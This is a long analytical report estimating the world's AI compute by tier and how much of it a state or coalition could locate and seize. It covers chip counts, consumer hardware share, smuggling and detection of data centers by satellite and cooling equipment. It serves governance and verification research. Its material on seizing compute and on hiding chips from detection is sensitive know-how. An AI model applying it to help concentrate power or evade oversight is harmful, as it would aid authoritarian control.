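# How much AI compute could be seized: large data centers and scattered consumer hardware

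## What a seizure of AI compute would involve

AI compute is the hardware capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it consists of specialized chips in large data centers, the biggest of which draw as much power as a small city. The rest is in company server rooms, universities and homes, and includes gaming cards, laptops and phones. Hardware is the input to AI that a state can most easily seize. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can copy code, data and finished models at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it can stop others from using it.

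A state or coalition of states, here called a consolidator, might try to bring all significant AI compute under its control. Its success would depend on two open questions: what share of the world's AI compute it could locate and take, and whether the compute it missed, the remainder, would matter. The remainder would matter if the people holding it could still train a capable model or run an existing one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how many AI chips governments could not quickly locate, what fraction of the world's compute consists of gaming cards and consumer processors, and how likely it is that someone could repurpose that hardware for dangerous work.

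### Chips, operations and memory

Nearly all current AI uses neural networks, whose arithmetic consists mostly of steps that do not depend on one another, so a chip built for the purpose can do many of them at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's near future, gives this as the reason graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips far outperform ordinary processors on AI work. GPUs were originally made for drawing computer graphics, and gaming cards still have much in common with data center chips.

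That similarity makes it hard to say what counts as an AI chip. The *Compute Forecast* sets a minimum of roughly a quarter of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a standard data center chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty also from MIRI, sets no minimum and counts any hardware that its owner could configure to train or run AI. A count of the world's compute that used a minimum like the *Compute Forecast*'s would exclude even a billion phones.

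Computing work is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, and performs 989 trillion FLOPs per second (about 10^15) at 16-bit precision. An H100-equivalent is that much speed, whatever chips supply it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts by 8-bit speed instead. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by that measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The two conventions give different totals for any chip whose ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed differs from the H100's.

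Training means producing or improving a model, and the compute it requires is measured in total FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, working in 8-bit precision at half their peak speed, would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. A single H100 would need 32 years, and 100,000 of them would need less than three hours. Inference means running a finished model. It takes up most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models, but one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, according to Sastry and colleagues. A seizure that ended all training outside the consolidator's control could therefore leave much inference running.

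How useful hardware is depends on its memory speed as well as its operations per second. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that when a language model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens (fragments of words) at once, and arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs. When the model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and memory speed becomes the limit because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

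By their figures, a stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory, the kind data center chips use, delivers about 1,638 gigabytes per second, while a module of ordinary DDR5 memory delivers 51. If a model's parameters fill 40 gigabytes and it uses all of them for every token, reading them once takes about 0.024 seconds from the stack and 0.78 seconds from the module. That limits output to about 40 tokens a second with the stack and little more than one with the module, however fast the processor. Real machines combine several stacks or modules, and gaming cards have faster memory than DDR5, so the gap varies a lot.

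Memory capacity matters too, because chips have to hold both the model and its key-value cache, a running store of the text so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of current chips, reports that the cache can be about as large as the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Operators split larger models across several chips, which then exchange small messages at every step, and Ma and Patterson argue that delay on the links between chips matters more than bandwidth, the amount of data the links can carry per second. With the methods of 2025, training needs so much more bandwidth than inference that, according to Scher and colleagues, slow cables would effectively limit a group of chips to inference. A thousand H100s in one hall and a thousand spread across a thousand homes have the same total in H100-equivalents, but only those in the hall form a cluster,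 a set of chips in one place with links fast enough to work on a single task.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless prefer operations per second as the main measure, arguing that the other properties matter less for training (though their own limit on cluster size also counts memory). The measure is weaker for inference. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are probably still the best common unit for counting what exists, if only because most of the data use them, but they overstate what loosely linked devices with little memory can do with a large model.

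### Three tiers of hardware

It helps to sort the world's AI compute into three tiers.

- Large data centers are sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites down to about this size.
- The middle tier runs from a single server with a few AI chips in a university department up to several thousand chips in a company's own server room or a small cloud provider's hall.
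- Consumer devices are gaming cards, desktop and laptop chips, phones and whatever else shops sell to individuals.

The middle tier differs from consumer devices more in setting than in size. For example, a laboratory's eight H100s belong to the middle tier, while a hobbyist's ten gaming cards count as consumer devices.

The middle tier is easy to overlook because the natural contrast is between a giant data center and a gaming computer. Sastry and colleagues want rules to cover "industrial-scale" compute and exempt consumers. They cite as a model the October 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, which required reporting for clusters starting at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A university cluster of 500 H100s has one two-hundredth of that compute, but still far more than any home. The threshold makes sense for sparing small users, but an estimate of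 what a consolidator could take should count mid-sized clusters separately.

Ownership figures don't show the size of the middle tier either. The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. The other owners include CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company with 850 megawatts of active data center capacity, as well as national laboratories, dozens of smaller cloud firms and ordinary businesses that buy their own chips. Much of these other owners' hardware is in large data centers, while some of the hyperscalers' hardware may be elsewhere.

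### Locating, removing, controlling and disabling

"Seizure" covers four different acts, and a consolidator could succeed at one and fail at another.

Locating hardware means learning where it is, who holds it and roughly how much there is. A satellite picture of a large data center is not enough to identify AI hardware, since most such buildings hold general-purpose computers, as Sastry and colleagues note. Someone has to look inside or get sales or electricity records.

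Removing hardware requires trucks, custody and somewhere to put it. Chips need power, cooling and network links to run at a new site. Scher and colleagues would move clusters of under 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger facilities, but they warn that states might first have to build more data center space. For consumer devices, removal is nearly the only physical option, because states can't post a guard beside every gaming computer.

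A consolidator can also take control of hardware without moving it. Users reach a chip through a network, and whoever physically holds the chip decides whose instructions get through, at the crudest by unplugging the network cable or cutting the power. At a large data center, control in place might require only an order to the company that owns the chips and some people on site to make sure staff obey it. That company is often a cloud provider rather than the AI developer using the chips. Epoch AI reports that, as of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rented the vast majority of their chips from cloud companies. Control in place is likely the easiest way to gain compute, and it keeps the chips running.

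Unlike removing chips or controlling them in place, disabling or destroying them denies them to everyone, including the consolidator. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states scrapped both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Disabling or destroying chips could be enough for a consolidator that only wants to have no rivals, but not for one that wants to use the compute.

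The consolidator could disable chips without visiting them. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip with a digital license that a regulator would renew periodically. If the license ran out, the chip would slow down or stop wherever it was, so the consolidator would not have to find it. They call mechanisms of this type highly speculative and warn that attackers could use them against the chips' owners. Adding one to chips already in use would be harder still, because existing chips were not designed to withstand tampering by a state and owners could refuse the update.

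### The seizable share

For hardware that a consolidator does have to find, the acts combine into a simple sum:

$$S = \sum_i w_i \, p_i \, q_i$$

Here $i$ runs over the three tiers. The weight $w_i$ is the tier's share of the world's AI compute, $p_i$ is the chance that the consolidator locates a given unit of compute in that tier, and $q_i$ is the chance that it then takes the unit, by removing it or controlling it in place. $S$ is the seizable share, and $1 - S$ is the remainder. The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

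| Tier | Share of compute | Chance of being located | Chance of being taken once located | Seized | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | 80% | 100% | 95% | 76% | 4% |
| Middle tier | 15% | 50% | 80% | 6% | 9% |
| Consumer devices | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Total | 100% | | | 82.5% | 17.5% |

With these inputs, the middle tier holds 15% of all the compute and about half of the compute that escapes seizure. Doubling the success rate of the search for consumer devices, from 20% to 40%, would give the consolidator another half a percentage point of the total. Raising the share seized from the middle tier from 50% to 80% would add 3.6 points. Other inputs would give different results, and the weight of consumer devices depends heavily on the minimum set for what counts as AI compute.

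The chances rise with the time available for the search and fall if owners are warned and start hiding hardware. They also differ between a consolidator's own territory and a rival's, where a data center may be visible in satellite images but out of reach. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside control, not their proportion, so a percentage can be misleading. For every ten million H100-equivalents in the world, missing 1% would leave 100,000 outside control. That is as many as one of the very largest data centers holds, although they would not all be in one place.

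Each term depends on different evidence. The weights come from estimates of chip sales and ownership. They have to be shares of computing capacity rather than of chips, because data center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, by the estimate of Sastry and colleagues. The chance of locating hardware can be estimated from sales records and from what an outside observer can learn from power supply, cooling and construction. The best guide to the chance of seizing hardware once it is located is probably the record of past seizures, including those of household equipment. Written plans for a round-up are relevant to both chances, but as forecasts rather than results. Whether the remaining compute would matter is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from experiments in training models over the ordinary internet, measurements of what single machines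 can run, and theory.

### Plans written for another purpose

Most published plans for collecting AI chips come from people who want to stop dangerous AI development, and who know that the same inventories, inspections and transfers would help someone seeking lasting power. Sastry and colleagues call the governance of compute "a double-edged sword" that could entrench authoritarian regimes, and Barnett and Scher see "a major risk of authoritarian control" in centralized control of compute. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their own plan could be abused in this way, but say that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian control.

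The purpose of a seizure affects how far the plans' estimates apply to it. A treaty body that wants to prevent large training runs can leave sixteen H100s in private hands, as the MIRI draft does. Someone consolidating power who also wants to stop others from running capable models might not be able to leave them that many. Scher and colleagues expect help from whistleblowers, because they assume that states would sign such a treaty only amid widespread fear of AI. Someone consolidating power could not count on that help, and technicians who would have reported hidden chips under a treaty might instead help to hide them. But they could use methods that these plans rule out or avoid, such as searching homes for gaming cards.

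## How much AI compute exists and who holds it

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so the best public counts are estimated from revenue. Epoch AI publishes them in linked databases that cover the chips sold, the companies that own them, the AI developers that use them and the countries where they end up. None of the databases includes consumer devices, so any estimate of those devices' share of the world's compute has to be made separately and is much rougher.

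### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the compute in the count, and Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated average price to get the number of chips sold. It then converts that number into H100-equivalents based on how fast the model is relative to an H100. For example, Epoch AI puts sales of the B200, from the generation after the H100, at about $19 billion in the first quarter of 2025. At roughly $37,000 each, that is about 521,000 chips. A B200 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

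Price is the weak step in the estimate, because few buyers disclose what they paid. The one good check comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. These errors are small for estimates of this kind, and they partly cancel in the total.

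Estimates for the other makers involve more guesswork. For Google's in-house AI chips, called TPUs, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and infers a price from the likely cost of the parts. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database's overview, the upper end of most 90% intervals is about twice the lower end.

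Epoch AI deliberately excludes Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and its gaming cards, although some AI developers use the gaming cards. It doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired, but this matters little while sales grow this fast.

### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the AI chips sold up to then totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the power used by the rest of the servers and the buildings that house them. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

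Fewer than that were running, because chips take time to install. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, about 12 million were. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year, so 16 million is probably the better estimate.

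The total has grown a lot since then. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the year, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At either rate, 20 million at the end of 2025 becomes roughly 50 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its recent work, reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twice the previous quarter's total. The 50 million figure is an extrapolation and could easily be off by 10 million either way, but it is a better basis for late 2026 than the older count.

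### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other figures are lower, between 60% and two-thirds. Some of the gap is probably due to different dates, and some comes from which chips people count. Epoch AI estimates that the five own about 60% of Nvidia's AI compute, so counting only Nvidia chips would give the 60% figure. The five's Nvidia chips make up about 37% of the world's AI compute. Google's TPUs add about 20 percentage points and Amazon's chips about 9, because Epoch AI assigns in-house chips to the company that designed them. AMD's AI chips, most of which go to Meta and Microsoft, make up most of the rest of the 71%.

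Google is the largest owner of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these were TPUs. All five hyperscalers are American companies, so a US government that wanted control could reach most of the world's AI compute through them.

Ownership is less clear outside the five. CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, or 5% of the 16 million. It cites an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next fifteen similar companies in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for compute, those fifteen average about 50,000 H100-equivalents or less, and a company of that size with several sites could have most of its chips in the middle tier. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, or 15% of the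 world's, belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't break down further. They include small cloud companies, firms that build data centers with backing from non-US governments, and businesses such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

The companies that own the compute are mostly not the ones developing the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

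| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 38% of the 16 million then running, or about half if only 12 million were running. The rest served smaller AI developers, open-weight models, scientific work and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media feeds. Many of those feed systems are now transformers, the same kind of neural network as a language model, and run on the same chips. A consolidator that took over only the leading developers' compute would leave at least as much outside its control, most of it in large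 data centers and ready for other uses.

That could change soon. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world total. They would hold about 80% within five years.

### Countries and sites

Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. These shares come from customs records. This method depends on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory and connections. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many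 of them are slower models.

In an older Epoch AI dataset, which covers AI supercomputers rather than chip shipments, the United States had about 75% of the compute in 2025. The dataset included only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so its agreement with the customs data is reassuring but not strong evidence. Companies' share of the compute in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019, when government laboratories still held much of it, to 80% in 2025.

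About 82% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. The remaining 18% would be about 9 million H100-equivalents at late-2026 levels, more than either OpenAI or Google DeepMind used a year earlier. American hyperscalers own some of it, so the US government could perhaps control that part through them, if the host governments allowed it.

The split by size of site is much less certain. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI survey, based partly on satellite images, of more than 60 very large sites that were running or under construction in July 2026. Together they came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute, an average of around 200,000 per site. Only three of the top 60 were in China. Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data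 center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

If 12 million is 27% of the world total, that total would be 44 million in July. At growth of 2.6-fold a year, it would be only about 32 million. The mismatch may come from counting unfinished sites. Either way, about 60 sites hold roughly a quarter to a third of the world's AI compute.

The other two-thirds or more could be in several hundred sites of 50,000 H100-equivalents or in several thousand of 5,000, and Epoch AI's ownership data don't show which. The hyperscalers' large share suggests big buildings. The unallocated 15% includes many of the small clouds and businesses, which suggests a middle tier of some size. A middle tier with 10–25% of all data center compute would fit what is known, but this is a guess.

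### The consumer share

Epoch AI's totals exclude every device in the consumer tier, so they can't give its share. That takes a separate sum:

$$C = \frac{\sum_j n_j s_j}{10^{15}}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of devices of type $j$ in use, $s_j$ is a typical device's dense 16-bit speed in operations per second ("dense" excludes shortcuts that skip zeros), and $C$ is the total in H100-equivalents.

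The inputs below are round assumptions, not survey results. In the blog post *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist DeLong (2026) puts his Mac Studio desktop at 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is probably about 50 trillion at 16 bits, or a twentieth of an H100's speed. Most home computers are far slower than his.

| Devices | Number in use | Speed of each (trillion operations per second) | Total (million H100-equivalents) |
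|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards and consoles | 250 million (150–400 million) | 30 (15–50) | 7.5 (2.3–20) |
| Other desktops and laptops | 1 billion (1–1.5 billion) | 2 (1–4) | 2 (1–6) |
| Phones and tablets | 5 billion (4–6 billion) | 1 (0.5–3) | 5 (2–18) |
| Total | | | 14.5 (5.3–44) |

The gaming row matters most, and we can check it against Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $115.3 billion of data center products in the year to January 2025, and these typically made up about 88% of its revenue in 2024. Everything else, which is mostly gaming cards, brought in about $16 billion. At the H100's average price of about $28,000, that would buy 560,000 H100s. But gaming cards are much cheaper for their speed. If a dollar buys three to five times as many operations in a gaming card, Nvidia sold 1.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of them that year. Six years of sales at that rate would come to 10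 to 17 million, but cards from earlier years are slower, so perhaps half of that, or 5 to 8 million, is in use. This is close to the table's 7.5 million.

Consumer devices hold about 22% of the world's AI compute in late 2026 by the central estimate, which is 14.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 50 million in data centers. The share is about 10% using the low estimate for consumer devices and 47% using the high one. A year earlier, when data centers held 20 million, the same consumer hardware would have been about 42% of the total.

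These figures assume that every device runs at peak speed all day. Very little consumer hardware could do that on AI work, so the next table removes the less useful parts of the total one at a time.

| Step | Left over (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| All consumer devices at peak speed | 14.5 (5.3–44) |
| Leave out phones and tablets, for battery and heat | 9.5 (3.3–26) |
| Leave out computers without a gaming card, for slow memory | 7.5 (2.3–20) |
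| Keep only gaming hardware with enough memory: 50% (30–70%) of the speed | 3.8 (0.7–14) |
| Count only the hours it is free: 33% (10–50%) | 1.3 (0.07–7) |

A phone at full load gets hot and slows down, and its battery soon runs out if it isn't charging. An ordinary laptop can stay plugged in, but its slow memory limits how fast it can run a model. Gaming cards are usually limited by how much memory they have, and many can't hold more than a small model. The table assumes that the cards with enough memory are faster than average, so they provide half of the cards' combined speed even though they make up fewer than half of the cards. The last row allows for machines that are switched off or busy with games.

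After all the reductions, consumer devices account for about 2% of the world's useful AI compute, with a range of 0.1% to 12%. The low end comes from multiplying several low guesses together and the high end from multiplying several high ones, so the true share is probably well inside the range.

The reduction for idle time is questionable because it suits a volunteer project, which can use a card only when its owner doesn't want it. Someone who bought cards to build a secret cluster would run them around the clock, as would a consolidator that had collected them. Without the reduction, the central figure is 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or 7%. For most purposes, a sensible weight for consumer devices in the seizable-share formula is therefore between 2% and 7%. The 22% weight is right only if every device is counted at its peak speed.

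### Pockets and desks

DeLong, by contrast, writes in the same post that most of the world's compute "now sits in people's pockets and on their desks". He guesses 10 billion trillion 8-bit operations per second for the whole world and 400 million trillion for supercomputers, heavily used cloud services and well-run company systems. By those figures, intensively used professional hardware has 4% of the total.

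An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that rate, his figure for professional hardware, 400 million trillion operations per second, equals about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 installed by September 2025. His world total equals about 5 million, roughly what Google alone owned at the end of 2025. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 come to 40 billion trillion operations per second, four times his world total and a hundred times his figure for professional hardware.

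One likely source of the error is a 2023 count of supercomputers and public clouds that DeLong also cites. It uses 64-bit operations, the high-precision arithmetic of scientific computing, which AI chips perform far more slowly than 8-bit operations. His estimate for everyone else's devices is more plausible. Subtracting the professional hardware from his world total leaves about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, close to the low estimate above. That is just under 20% of Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025 and about 9% of its count for a year later.

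Consumers would need more than 50 million H100-equivalents to hold most of the world's compute in late 2026, or about a billion machines like DeLong's Mac Studio. Even the high estimate of what they hold, 44 million, falls short. It would have been enough at the end of 2025, but only on generous assumptions about what every phone can do. DeLong doesn't expect much from this hardware, which he says is short of battery power, idle or doing trivial work most of the time, or behind security barriers. He thinks the professional 4% does about 80% of the real work.

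The claim was probably true not long ago. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) multiplied each year's spending on graphics processors by the operations per second that a dollar bought and by the share of chips likely to still be working. Assuming an average chip life of six years, it estimated about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second for all GPUs and TPUs in early 2023, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. The spending figures seem to include the graphics circuits built into laptops and phones.

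Dividing that by 10¹⁵ gives 4 million H100-equivalents. The chips in Epoch AI's sales table add up to about 400,000 by March 2023, or a tenth of the total (5–28% over the range). The comparison is loose because AI Impacts used 32-bit speeds for GPUs, which understates the speed of newer gaming cards at 16 bits, and Epoch AI's table leaves out Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and several other makers' chips from before 2024. The first error makes the data center share too high and the second makes it too low, but neither looks large enough for the true share to be near half.

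Data center compute then grew 50-fold by the end of 2025, and about 125-fold by late 2026 if the extrapolation is right. Consumer compute grew far more slowly, because people replace phones and gaming cards only every few years and pay roughly the same for the new ones. If the 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside Epoch AI's count had quadrupled by late 2026, they would now be about 14 million, which happens to match the central estimate. To keep nine-tenths of the total, consumers would have needed 450 million H100-equivalents, or more than one Mac Studio for every person alive. The trend favors a consolidator because each year a larger share of the world's compute is in hardware that only companies buy.

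### Chips that sales records lose

Sales records show who bought a chip or was supposed to receive it, and they can be wrong. Nvidia often sells to companies that assemble servers, and it books the revenue when it delivers the chips to them. The machines may then spend weeks or months in factories, ships and unfinished buildings. At the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold and 12 to 16 million were running, which left 4 to 8 million, or 20% to 40% of everything sold, not running. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory that these figures leave out. A consolidator with the assemblers' shipping records might find this hardware easier to take than chips in a working data center, since nobody is using it yet, and it would also be easier for an owner to divert.

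Smuggling into China shows how much AI compute can be diverted. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached China through 2025 in breach of US export controls, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of all the AI compute sold by then, and more than the roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents that Nvidia officially sold in China. The evidence is patchy. It comes from journalists' interviews, sale contracts, photographs of chips and court cases, and some of these sources probably describe the same chips. Still, even the low estimate is enough for 29 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

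Epoch AI's world total includes the smuggled chips, but under the wrong owners. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, whose chips are part of the 15% of the world's compute that Epoch AI can't break down. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of shipping at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. An inspector could work out how many chips were missing by comparing the orders with the racks, but would still have to find them.

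## What can be seen from outside: power, cooling and satellite images

A chip that has dropped out of the sales records still needs electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. An observer outside the building can look for the equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat. How much this reveals depends mostly on the size of the site and on whether the observer has electricity meter readings as well as pictures.

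### From a news story to a chip count

The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's survey of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers usually start from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, they learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. They then searched satellite images of Madison County, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they also found new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

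Next they check that the building is a data center. Warehouses and factories can look similar from above, but they rarely combine three features: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the walls, and a substation close by. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the company normally needs a local air quality permit, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each.

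Cooling is the best clue to how much power the site uses. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team wants to know the power first, because compute and cost follow from it, but often has little direct information. So it counts the cooling units and estimates how much heat each can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The estimates come from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The formula is then

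$$P = \frac{n \, c}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of cooling units, $c$ is the heat that each can remove, and $k$ allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result, $P$, is the site's IT power, which is the most electricity its computing equipment can draw. Multiplying $P$ by about 1.2 for a hyperscaler, or 1.4 for most other owners, gives the power of the whole site including cooling.

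The last step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network power. If the researchers don't know which chips a data center holds, they assume it holds the ones its owner was buying about three months earlier.

Based on the equipment's specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, although the researchers had tuned the model on some of the same data. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated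 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

### Google's site in Omaha

Google was clearing land for a data center in Omaha, Nebraska, by November 2021. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the first building's opening to April 2024, six months after its roof was complete, and the second's to November 2024. In October 2025, the third building had fans on two of its cooling towers, and workers were still installing the generators. By May 2026 it looked almost finished, so Epoch AI assumed it was running by the end of June.

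One of the buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this the cooling model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document allows a check, because it lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 212 \text{ MW}$$

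The match is very close. But Epoch AI estimates only 79 megawatts of IT power per building, so it must have used other evidence for that figure or allowed for a lot of spare cooling. Three buildings total 237 megawatts and hold an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| Omaha site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
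| One building, April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 2.0 kW |
| Two buildings, November 2024 | 158 MW | 88,000 | 1.8 kW |
| Three buildings, June 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW |
| Five buildings, July 2028 (projected) | 395 MW | 904,000 | 0.44 kW |

Each building adds the same amount of power, but the third added almost three times as much compute as the first because its chips are newer, so the 1.2 kilowatts is an average over several generations of hardware. Among other sites, Epoch AI's latest figures put SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1.27. The Chinese site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* needs 2.1 because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

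### Pictures against company statements

Satellite images can also be used to check what companies say about their own sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before supports that. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but its schedule also slipped. It first promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later said that the first phase would be finished in December 2026, which fits the images much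 better.

xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. It began removing the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Images also allowed a rough estimate of the site's power supply. The local utility had said that one substation would provide 150 megawatts. A second substation looked about the same size, which suggested another 150 megawatts and was consistent with the utility's later statements.

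Both cases began with a known address. The Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite images are a poor way to find a data center whose location is unknown, because the buildings can look too generic. It adds that the images show construction much better than daily operation. Heat images help with the latter, and one in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* shows which substations and cooling systems are under load. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared especially promising because the heat of a large computing site is hard to mask. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with inspections of suspect sites.

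### How much the public survey has found

In November 2025 the survey covered 13 sites, all in the United States. They had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44% in September 2026, based on 86 sites. By December 3 it was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

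The latest count is 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest average about 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If the rest are similar, the 99 sites hold around 17 million H100-equivalents, and about 37 million are running worldwide. That fits the estimate of roughly 50 million sold by late 2026 if about a quarter of those are still waiting to be installed.

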